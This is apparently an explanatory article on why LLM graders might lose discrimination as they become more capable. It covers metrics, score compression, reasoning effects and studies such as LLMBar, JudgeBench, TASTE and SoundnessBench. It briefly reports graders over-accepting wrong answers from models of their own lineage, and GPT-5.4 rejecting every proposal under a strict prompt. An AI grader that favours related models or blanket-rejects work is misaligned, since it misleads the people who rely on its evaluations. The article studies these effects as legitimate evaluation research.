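# Why model graders may lose discrimination as they become more capable

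## What it means for a model grader to discriminate

A model grader is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other language models. Developers use graders because a single test of a new model can produce thousands of answers, and human reading is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and helped make it standard. Researchers also call the grader a judge, an evaluator or a verifier. The model that writes the answers is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for what training adjusts.

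Grades can rank models, when averaged over many questions, or act as a reward in training. In training, the policy writes several answers, the grader scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both uses fail if the grader cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

Some researchers suspect that model graders become worse at telling better answers from worse ones as they become more capable, although one would expect graders, as language models themselves, to improve along with the models they grade. This suspicion covers three separate claims about the cause: more capable graders bunch their scores, favour fluent or familiar text, or make the same mistakes as the models they grade. Evidence for one claim can be evidence against another.

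### How a model grades

In pointwise grading, the grader sees one answer at a time and gives it a number or a verdict. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that both methods have drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so a full comparison of 100 models takes 4,950 pairings per question. Pointwise grading avoids this problem but may miss small differences that a side-by-side comparison would show, and its absolute scores are likely to shift if a different model does the grading.

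The grader's prompt usually contains a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with a description of what each score means. For questions with a known solution, it may also contain a reference answer. The order of the prompt's contents can affect the result. A pairwise grader may favour whichever answer comes first, and the cautious remedy is to run every comparison twice with the answers swapped and count a win only if both runs agree. Pointwise grading also has order effects, which *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) traces to the position of the score options in the rubric and the order of the criteria.

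Checking a grader requires answers with gold labels, which are verdicts that researchers take as correct because they come from a test, a proof, a known answer or experts who agree. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, advise collecting labelled answers from several models, since a grader may make different errors on each model's text. Gold labels are easy to get for arithmetic and for code with tests. For essays or advice, researchers usually rely on a panel of people instead, and a grader that judges a case correctly is marked wrong if the panel is mistaken.

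### Discrimination as a probability

Discrimination is how reliably a grader ranks a better answer above a worse one. Draw one answer at random from the sound ones and one from the flawed ones, and write $S_+$ and $S_-$ for their scores. Discrimination is then

$$D = P(S_+ > S_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_+ = S_-).$$

The estimate is the average over every pairing of a sound answer with a flawed one, where a pairing counts as 1 if the sound answer scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) applies the same formula to the confidence scores of a model's own answers. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what random scoring would give on average. Below 0.5, flawed answers tend to score higher than sound ones.

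In statistics, $D$ is known as the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of sound answers that pass against the share of flawed answers that pass, as the pass mark moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. Because the curve covers every possible pass mark, $D$ does not depend on choosing a particular one.

Half credit for ties is a convention, and other conventions give very different results. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that orders 40% of pairs correctly and 10% wrongly, and ties on the other half. It scores 40% if ties count as failures, 90% if they count as successes, and 65% if they are broken at random, which is the same as half credit. *Ties Matter* (2023) showed that the choice can even change which automatic text metric looks best, because a statistic that treats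 each tie as a wrongly ordered pair is biased against metrics that tie often. The share of ties is worth reporting next to $D$, because half credit can hide the difference between ties and errors. A grader that never ties and is right on 65% of pairs has the same $D$ as one that is right on 30% and ties on the rest, though only the first ever orders a pair wrongly.

$D$ also depends on which pairs go into the average. Pairs far apart in quality are easier to order than close ones. And if the sound and flawed answers come from different questions, a grader can get part of its $D$ from scoring answers to easy questions higher, since more of those are sound. Choosing the best of several answers to one question requires ordering the answers to that question correctly, and a $D$ pooled across questions can overstate how well the grader does this. Pairwise grading does not have this problem, because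 both answers respond to the same prompt. In that case $D$ is the share of correct picks plus half the share of ties.

### Three graders, one set of answers

Suppose three graders, A, B and C, score the same six answers on a ten-point scale. Gold labels mark three of the answers as sound and three as flawed. Grader C's scores are Grader B's rounded to whole numbers.

| Grader | Sound answers | Flawed answers | Average score | $D$ |
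|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| B | 9.2, 9.3, 9.4 | 9.0, 9.05, 9.1 | 9.18 | 1 |
| C | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

Grader A scores the sound answer higher in all nine pairings. Grader B does too, although its scores span less than half a point. This is score compression, which means using a narrow part of the scale, so that answers of different quality get close or equal scores. Grader C gives both answers the same score in all nine pairings and does no better than chance. A grader can therefore compress its scores without losing discrimination, as B does.

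Compression causes a loss of discrimination when the gaps between scores are smaller than the effect of rounding, as happened here, or of random variation between runs. The smallest gap between a sound and a flawed answer is a full point for A and a tenth of a point for B. If each score varies by up to a fifth of a point, A's order stays the same, but some of B's pairs can reverse.

With a language model, the lost detail may still exist in the probabilities the model computes for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it prints a score or verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a yes-or-no verdict as a one-bit reduction of the probability of "yes". The verdict's AUROC is valid, but it is full of ties and most of the ranking information is lost. Girrbach and colleagues compute a finer score from the next-token probabilities by averaging the whole-number ratings,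 each weighted by its probability. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the scale as an experimental variable, on the grounds that rescaling everything to 0–100 does not make two scales equivalent. A figure for $D$ therefore belongs to a model together with its prompt, its scale and the method of reading off the score, and a fall in $D$ may come from any of them.

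### Pass-or-fail grading

Many graders give only a verdict, correct or incorrect, and two rates describe them. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of sound answers that the grader passes. The false-acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of flawed answers that it passes. Papers that borrow from medical testing use the words sensitivity, for TPR, and specificity, for 1 − FAR. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

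$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{TPR} + 1 - \text{FAR}).$$

For a two-valued verdict, this equals $D$. A pair is ordered correctly when the sound answer passes and the flawed one fails, which has probability TPR × (1 − FAR). It ties when both pass or both fail. Adding half the probability of a tie gives the formula above.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of discrimination. A grader that passes everything is 50% accurate on a policy that is right half the time and 90% accurate on a policy that is right 90% of the time, although it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 in both cases. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy because it does not depend on the mix of sound and flawed answers. This property is close to indispensable for comparing generations of models, since that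 mix changes all the time.

The two rates also determine how far a measured pass rate strays from the truth. If a policy is right on a share $x$ of questions, the grader will pass a share

$$y = \text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FAR}\cdot(1-x).$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. This grader gives a pass rate of 60% to a policy that is right half the time and 84% to one that is right 90% of the time, so the real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. The shrinkage factor, here 0.6, is the share of correct answers the grader accepts (TPR) minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts (FAR). Statisticians call this difference Youden's J, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A weaker grader has a lower J and therefore makes policies look more alike.

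Two graders with the same balanced accuracy can make different kinds of errors. A lenient grader with a TPR of 0.95 and an FAR of 0.35 has a balanced accuracy of 0.8, and so does a strict grader with a TPR of 0.65 and an FAR of 0.05. The strict grader rejects 35% of good answers, while the lenient one accepts seven times as many bad ones. When the harm comes from accepting wrong answers, FAR should be reported separately.

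### Severity, calibration, consistency and agreement

Papers on graders report several other properties, and it is easy to read a change in one of them as a change in discrimination.

Severity is how high or low a grader scores on average, whatever the order in which it ranks answers. Graders A and B differ in severity by more than three and a half points and in discrimination not at all. The separation is explicit in the Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply to language models that rate hateful comments. The log-odds that rater $j$ gives comment $n$ the category $k$ rather than the one below it, on survey item $i$, are

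$$\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k,$$

where $\theta_n$ is the hatefulness of the comment, $\delta_i$ the difficulty of the item, $\alpha_j$ the severity of the rater and $\tau_k$ the threshold of the category. Severity takes the same amount off every comment, so on this scale it shifts the ratings without reordering the comments. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a related model with one more part, a factor that multiplies the quality of the answer. When the factor is large, a small difference in quality changes the likely score a good deal; when it is near zero, hardly at all. Testing specialists call this factor the discrimination parameter. It describes how sharply scores respond to quality, whereas $D$ describes how often the order comes out right.

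When a pass mark turns scores into verdicts, a difference in severity can look like a difference in discrimination. With a pass mark of 5.5, Grader A's verdicts are all correct, while Grader B passes every answer. B's balanced accuracy is therefore 0.5, even though its scores rank the answers perfectly. Raising B's pass mark to 9.15 removes every error. If someone upgrades a grader but keeps the old pass mark, an apparent loss of discrimination may be only a change in severity.

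Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. When a calibrated grader gives answers a 90% probability of being correct, about 90% of them are correct. Halving all its probabilities would destroy its calibration but leave $D$ unchanged. Conversely, if a policy is 60% accurate, a grader that gives each of its answers a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate between correct and incorrect answers.

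A grader is consistent if it gives the same answer the same score on repeated runs. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) stresses that a model that is reliable in this sense can be consistently wrong, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines the corresponding statistic as "consistency, not correctness". A grader that always printed 9, like Grader C, would be perfectly consistent. Averaging several runs helps when random variation changes the order of close scores, but it cannot correct an error that recurs in every run.

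Agreement with people is the most common yardstick for graders, and for open-ended questions it is often the only one. It reflects discrimination only to the extent that people's verdicts are right. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa measure whether two sources give the same labels more often than they would by chance, but Collot and colleagues argue that accuracy should be measured instead where the truth is known. If people prefer a polished wrong answer to a clumsy right one, a grader that shares their preference agrees with them but discriminates badly, and a better grader would agree with them less. Correlation with human scores has a further limitation, which Sunkavalli stresses, because two graders can correlate equally well with people even when one scores everything far lower than the other.

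Judging single answers well is also different from ranking whole models well. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2025) tests graders by averaging the scores they give each model's answers and checking the resulting ranking of models. Random errors largely cancel in such an average, so a grader with a modest $D$ may still rank models correctly. A bias for or against a particular model does not cancel, however many answers are averaged. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which graders' quality at judging answers did not match their quality at ranking models.

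### Three claims about capable graders

$D(g, a)$ denotes the discrimination of grader generation $g$ on the answers of policy generation $a$. Two of the three claims concern different comparisons between these values.

The fixed-answer claim is that stronger graders rank the same set of answers less accurately than weaker graders, so $D(2, a) < D(1, a)$. We can test it by running graders of increasing capability on one set of answers with gold labels, keeping the prompt and scale constant. The claim gains support if $D$ falls as capability rises and loses support if $D$ rises or stays level. Higher average scores or a narrower spread are not evidence either way, as Graders A and B show. If $D$ falls for the printed scores but stays level for the underlying probabilities, the output format is causing the loss.

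The moving-answer claim is that each generation of graders separates the answers of its own generation of models less well than the last one did: $D(2, 2) < D(1, 1)$. Here both the grader and the answers change. Invented numbers show how this can hold while the fixed-answer claim fails:

| | Old policy's answers | New policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| New grader | 0.90 | 0.78 |

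The new grader discriminates better in both columns, yet a laboratory that always grades its latest policy with its latest grader sees discrimination drop from 0.85 to 0.78 along the diagonal. One possible cause is range restriction, in which measured reliability falls because the graded answers are closer in quality. A falling diagonal supports the moving-answer claim, and a level or rising one counts against it. Determining whether the graders have become worse also requires the other two cells.

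The same-lineage claim is that, as models improve, a grader misses a growing share of the errors made by a policy of its own lineage. Two models share a lineage if they descend from a common base model, are successive versions of one model, had heavily overlapping training data, or are linked by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The claim gains support if the grader's false-acceptance rate on the related policy's wrong answers rises from one generation to the next, and loses support if the rate stays level or falls.

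Attributing a rise in the rate at which a grader passes wrong answers to shared lineage requires a control, such as an unrelated grader of similar ability grading the same answers. If the unrelated grader's rate rises just as fast, the errors have become harder for graders in general to spot. If the related grader also passes more correct answers, it has become more lenient. A gap between related and unrelated graders that stays constant over generations would show that lineage matters, but not that it matters more as models improve.

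A lineage effect would also distort comparisons between policies. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that corrections for grader error become inaccurate, and can even reverse the sign of a comparison, when the grader's error rates differ between policies. Suppose two policies are each right 60% of the time, and one is related to the grader. The grader passes 90% of the right answers from both, but it also passes 20% of the unrelated policy's wrong answers and 50% of the related policy's. The pass rates are then 62% for the unrelated policy and 74% for the related one, a gap of 12 points even though the two are equally accurate.

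A grader can miss a larger share of errors while missing fewer errors in total. If a policy is wrong 40% of the time and the grader accepts 20% of the wrong answers, it accepts eight wrong answers in every hundred answers graded. If a later policy is wrong 10% of the time and the grader accepts 50% of the wrong answers, it accepts five in every hundred.

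## Whether more capable models grade the same answers better

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tests the fixed-answer claim directly by running eight graders on the same four datasets. Four of the graders are Qwen3 models from Alibaba with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). The other four are successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax: M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7. The Qwen3 series comes close to a controlled experiment on size. The MiniMax series shows the effect of switching to each new release but does not isolate which change in training caused a difference.

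Three of the datasets are pairwise. LLMBar has 419 adversarial pairs that test whether a grader can tell which answer followed its instruction. PandaLM supplied 894 pairs on a broad range of topics. Another 1,997 pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Judge's Verdict is pointwise and has 200 answers to technical questions, each labeled on a three-level scale. Two models from other companies, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, were reference points.

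| Dataset | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion | Best grader tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Yang and colleagues compared each grader with the next one in its series using McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs that exactly one of the two graders judged correctly. If the graders are equally good, each should be right on about half of those pairs. Comparing six steps on three pairwise datasets required eighteen tests, enough to make at least one false positive more likely than not at the usual 5% threshold, so the team applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. Only two differences remained significant, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.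 That step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar and by a smaller amount on the Arena sample. No step between MiniMax releases reached the 5% threshold even before the correction, and none changed pairwise accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

Small steps can add up across the Qwen3 series. From one end to the other, accuracy rose by more than 21 points on LLMBar and by 6 on the Arena sample, and in both cases the 95% intervals do not overlap. Accuracy fell by one point on PandaLM and by six and a half on Judge's Verdict. The fixed-answer claim predicts falls like these, but they amount to about nine of 894 pairs and thirteen of 200 answers, and the intervals overlap heavily.

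Noisy labels may explain the result on Judge's Verdict, where the best grader already agreed with the labels slightly more than human annotators did (a kappa of 0.62 against 0.56). They do not explain the result on PandaLM, where the best grader reached a kappa of 0.75 against a human ceiling of 0.92. The labels there left plenty of room for improvement, but larger graders did no better.

Two known biases were smaller in more accurate graders. Swapping the order of the two answers in LLMBar changed Qwen3-1.7B's verdict on 32% of pairs and the MiniMax graders' verdicts on 12 to 15%. The bias measured by padding an answer with harmless generic text was 55% for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 13% for the MiniMax models. Across the eight graders, accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with the rate of verdict changes after swapping. That figure comes from one dataset and only two model families, but it is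 some evidence against the idea that stronger graders rely more on superficial features of this kind.

Asking the same grader again helped very little. Yang and colleagues drew up to five verdicts per pair, with the randomness of the output turned up, and took the majority. This works well if the errors are independent, but the error correlation between repeated votes on LLMBar was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 graders and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax ones. With a correlation of $\rho$, $K$ votes carry about as much information as

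$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. At $\rho = 0.95$, five votes are worth 1.04. Qwen3-1.7B accordingly went from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, a much smaller gain than it got from the step to 4 billion parameters.

### Pairs with one right answer

The labels in PandaLM and Chatbot Arena are people's preferences, and people can prefer a polished wrong answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to avoid this problem. They took questions with checkable solutions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known solution or, for code, by running test cases. They dropped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. From the rest, they made 350 pairs, each with a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question.

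The same model wrote both answers to each question, so they tend to look alike and style gives the grader little help. The grader has to find the error, often by solving the problem itself. GPT-4o got only about 57% of these pairs right, little better than guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to write out long working before it answers, got about 75%.

Both models are now long out of date, and comparing only two graders gives little evidence about the size of the effect. Its direction fits a wider pattern. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that models that solve more questions also tend to grade the answers better. GLM-5.1's 90% on LLMBar is a better guide to how well 2026 models can grade, but neither figure would apply to the answers of newer policies, whose errors are harder to spot.

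### Research proposals and expert taste

Much of what people would like models to grade has no known solution. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses proposals for AI safety research, partly because developers hope to hand some of that research to AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four researchers read each set of three proposals. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

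At the start, two researchers who had worked alone preferred the same proposal for a prompt only 53% of the time. After the discussions, labels given with strong confidence matched the preferences of researchers from the other pair 68% of the time. Labels given with medium or weak confidence still matched them no more often than chance.

The benchmark therefore includes only the clearest cases. One researcher, the labeller, must have reported strong confidence on both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, and no proposal may appear in more than ten pairs. This leaves 92 pairs from 50 proposals, and in 74 of them the two proposals answer different prompts. For many of those, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues estimated human performance indirectly. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from the two researchers who had not discussed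 it with the labeller. The higher score went to the labeller's choice in 77% of cases. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement with the labeller was 83%.

Nineteen models took the same test at their highest reasoning effort, with each pair shown in both orders. Their scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. All the others were within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks at the time.

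With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Even the top score, Fable 5's 60%, could be luck. If nineteen graders guessed independently, once per pair, the best of them would reach 60% about half the time. Luck is a somewhat less likely explanation for Fable 5 because its accuracy rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

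Baig and colleagues also ran a harder setup, where the model scored one proposal at a time from 1 to 5, to two decimal places, and they compared the two scores to get its preference. Fable 5 went from 46% at low effort to 58% at maximum effort, nearly the same as when it saw the two proposals side by side. It was the only model that gained from extra reasoning in both setups. Extra reasoning seems to help less reliably here than on problems with a solution, where a grader can use it to find the answer.

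One source of error is that the models judged proposals by how well they answered their prompts. The rubric, which both the researchers and the models saw, instructed graders not to focus on this. Yet when two proposals were written for the same prompt, the models' justifications relied on fit to the prompt 42% of the time, against 5% when the prompts differed. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 different-prompt pairs right. If that figure and its overall accuracy of 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the 18 same-prompt pairs right, well below chance. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs. On this small sample, the models' errors look more like consistent use of the wrong criterion than an inability to see differences between proposals.

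### How much weight TASTE can bear

Commenters raised several objections to the benchmark when the team posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. Since the researchers' agreement was near chance before discussion, the commenter doubted that the results showed models to be worse than human researchers. In reply, the team conceded that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after a discussion, and argued that a good reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a scripted debate with itself.

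The grader-replacement experiment somewhat supports that reply. Yang and colleagues had two graders debate LLMBar pairs for up to three rounds, and weak graders improved greatly with a strong partner. Qwen3-4B paired with GLM-5.1 scored 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate raised the weak grader only to about the strong one's level. This result is uncertain because the software recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it could not parse a first-round verdict, and it did not log how often that happened.

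Another commenter thought that both the researchers and the models had too few resources for grading. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Of the researchers' disagreements, 9% arose because one of them did not know of relevant earlier work, and another 17% because one had misread the proposal. More time and a search tool might therefore raise the scores of both groups, but it is unclear from the present data which would gain more.

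Errors in the labels also lower a grader's measured score, but a rough calculation suggests that they account for only a small part of the gap. Suppose that each pair has a truly better proposal, and that the labeller and an independent researcher each pick it with probability $q$, making independent errors. They agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

and agreement of 77% gives $q \approx 0.87$. A perfect grader would then match the labels 87% of the time, and a grader that matches 60% of them would be right about 64% of the time. That is still a long way from good.

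A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes there are correct grades for the labels to approximate. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about what would work, such as how well a technique would generalise. A further 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which expectations were right, so a grader that predicted results better than the researchers would lose marks where it disagreed with them. There may also be no correct way to weight the three criteria.

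The models may also have been at a disadvantage because Opus 4.6 both wrote the proposals and graded them in several rounds of selection that kept the best of many drafts. Those rounds probably removed many of the weaknesses that a model can detect and left differences that affect people's grades more than models' grades. The models might do better on unselected proposals.

Models look much stronger when experiments settle the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let each design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The score depends on how much computation a model needs to match the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert, a multiplier of 2.3 with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and models have improved quickly on this measure since December 2025. *TasteVal* tests the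 ability to do research with feedback after every experiment, whereas a model grading proposals gets no feedback. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute a score near chance on TASTE to a general lack of research judgement. The narrower reading is that skill at research is not enough for a model to predict which written plan a group of experts will prefer.

### Sound and unsound research plans

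Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, studied a less subjective question, whether a planned experiment can test its hypothesis. They began with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and kept papers whose reviewers agreed closely on soundness. They classed papers with a mean soundness score of 3 or more as high and those with 2 or less as low, and excluded the rest. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. The benchmark has 641 high-soundness and 458 low-soundness proposals, over ten times as many items as TASTE.

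Twelve models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, passed an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. Under a stricter prompt to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, they passed 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones. Their average ability to discriminate between the two, measured by balanced accuracy, barely changed, going from 58.9% to 58.2%.

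Differences between models show more than the average. The balanced accuracies below follow from the pass rates that Ho and colleagues report.

| Grader | Unsound proposals passed, standard prompt | Balanced accuracy, standard prompt | Balanced accuracy, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 52.2% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 56.1% | 64.3% |
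| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.4% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.4% | 58.6% | 56.2% |

With the standard prompt, the newer model scores higher in both the GPT and Gemini lines, and GPT-5.4 beats GPT-4o by more than 17 points. Size alone adds almost nothing, judging by the two Qwen3.5 models. Reasoning models are not clearly better graders either. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which Ho and colleagues list as non-reasoning models, reached 63.7% and 58.9%, while the reasoning models Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 62.7% and 56.1%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison rules out only a very large effect of reasoning.

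With the strict prompt, the order of the two GPT models reverses, and GPT-5.4 does worse than GPT-4o. This reversal doesn't clearly support the fixed-answer claim, because GPT-5.4 followed the instruction to be strict so thoroughly that it rejected all 1,099 proposals. Its verdicts therefore carried no information, and its balanced accuracy is 50% regardless of how well it could tell the proposals apart. A finer score, read from the same model's probabilities, might still have ranked them well. But anyone who uses only the verdicts still loses discrimination, and a prompt written for an older grader could cause that loss as soon as the grader is upgraded.

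The labels are also imperfect because the conference reviewers had read the whole paper, and a plan can look sound but fail for reasons that only the results reveal. To check this, twelve machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, one researcher per proposal. The models' average false-acceptance rate against these new labels was 64.8%. The mismatch between plans and full papers may therefore explain part of the models' leniency, but most of it remains.

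### Whether capability ever lowers discrimination

None of these experiments shows a clear fall in discrimination as graders become more capable. Gains are strongest on LLMBar and JudgeBench, where a grader can check an answer against an instruction or solve the problem itself, so a better problem solver has an advantage. On research plans the gains depend on the model and the prompt, and on expert taste they are hard to detect.

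Small declines could still have gone unnoticed. The PandaLM results are consistent with the largest Qwen3 model scoring anywhere from about five points below the smallest to about three points above it. On TASTE, two models would have to differ by about 14 points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. Testing several generations of one model family, with a fixed prompt, on datasets of a few thousand objectively labeled pairs would reduce this uncertainty considerably.

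The most plausible cause of a real decline is the way models respond to instructions. GPT-5.4 rejected everything when prompted to be strict, and the models in TASTE gave too much weight to a prompt despite a rubric instruction not to focus on it. If models respond more strongly to any request in their context as they improve, a careless grading prompt may impair a strong grader more than a weak one. That would be a fault in how the grader is used, and a developer could correct it by retesting the prompt on labelled answers after each upgrade.

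## Why graders give many answers the same score

GPT-5.4 rejected every research plan under a strict prompt, which was an extreme case of score compression. Compression is usually partial and more often happens near the top of the scale. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to 2,284 questions from 0 to 5, and it gave 78.9% of the answers the top mark. Two of those answers drawn at random would tie at least 62% of the time (0.789 squared).

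Many of the answers that received top marks deserved them, so a large number of top marks does not prove that a grader is bad. On the science and competition-mathematics questions in the set, which have known solutions, GPT-5-mini's scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.913.

### How answers come to share a score

Graders may give high marks because they see each answer alone. Most answers from recent models are fluent and relevant, so each looks strong when there is nothing to compare it with. Girrbach and colleagues offer this explanation for the high marks they found, but they did not test it, for instance by showing the grader a stronger answer first. A grader without a comparison may well fall back on a habitual mark, but that mark need not be high. Eleven of the twelve graders in Sunkavalli's study marked Brazilian school essays below the human reference.

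The scale limits how many different scores a grader can give. If a grader uses only 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, in equal proportions, about half of all random pairs of answers will tie, however finely the grader's internal probabilities distinguish them. In experiments, ties usually become rarer on finer scales.

Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant partly by rewarding preferred outputs, may add to the problem. These rewards favour the single best output and do little to preserve a realistic spread of probability over the alternatives. A model that once put 40% on a score of 8 and 30% on a 7 might afterwards put 95% on the 8. This is plausible, but the experiments in this section do not test it, because they all use models that have already been post-trained. A direct test would compare the probabilities that a base model and its post-trained version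 assign to each score for the same answers.

Finally, many grading prompts ask for written reasoning before the score. Once a grader has written that a proof is correct apart from a minor gap, it puts nearly all the probability on the score that fits this sentence, even though another run might have produced a different sentence and score. Direct experimental evidence supports this effect of written reasoning.

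### Two answers with the same most likely score

Suppose a grader's next-token probabilities for two answers are as follows, and that Answer X is the better one.

| Score | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| **Probability-weighted mean** | **8.20** | **7.55** |

The most likely score is 8 for both answers, so a grader that always gives its most likely score rates them equally, even though X's mean score is 0.65 points higher. If the grader draws each score at random from these probabilities, it scores X higher 53.5% of the time, Y higher 9% of the time and both the same 37.5% of the time. So the same probabilities produce both frequent ties and scores that change from run to run.

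Now suppose the grader reasons first and concludes that each answer is good with small flaws. It might then put 97% on an 8 for both answers, with 2% on a 9 and 1% on a 7 for X, and 1% on a 9 and 2% on a 7 for Y. The means are now 8.01 for X and 7.99 for Y. X is still ahead, but a gap this small can easily reverse if the grader reasons differently.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a grader's judgment distribution with its mode. It also compared grading with and without brief reasoning. The graders were GPT-4o and three models with seven or eight billion parameters, one trained for grading. The test pairs came from RewardBench and MT-Bench, which have human preference labels, and ties earned half credit. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

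Reasoning narrowed the score distributions in every setting where the spread was reported. When GPT-4o scored single answers from RewardBench on a nine-point scale, the average standard deviation was about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.8 and 0.5. On average across the four graders, removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of the mean by 6.5 points but the accuracy of the mode by only 1.4.

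The mean outperforms the mode mostly because it breaks ties. Without reasoning, Llama's mode tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the preferred answer 69% of the time. Counting each tie as half correct would have given 50%, so breaking ties accounts for about 6.7 points (0.35 × 19) of the total 7.1-point gain, from 72.2% to 79.3%. By the same calculation, it accounts for 3.7 points of GPT-4o's 4.0-point gain. The graders' probabilities therefore contained ranking information that their printed scores lacked.

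A standard identity shows where the spread goes when a grader reasons. If $S$ is the score and $R$ the reasoning that precedes it, then over many runs

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(S\mid R)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[S\mid R]).$$

The first term is the average spread in scores once the reasoning is fixed, and the second is how much the expected score varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. The probabilities from a single run reflect only the spread within that run. Capturing the rest requires running the grader several times with fresh reasoning and averaging the scores.

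Reasoning is not generally harmful. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it mostly helped the smaller models with pairwise ranking, and removing it made little difference to GPT-4o's single-answer scores (the accuracy of the mean rose by 0.6 points on RewardBench). These graders date from 2024 and wrote only short explanations. Long reasoning can help a grader catch errors it would otherwise miss, as o1-preview's lead on JudgeBench suggests, and this can outweigh any loss of detail in the scores.

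### Twelve graders on single answers

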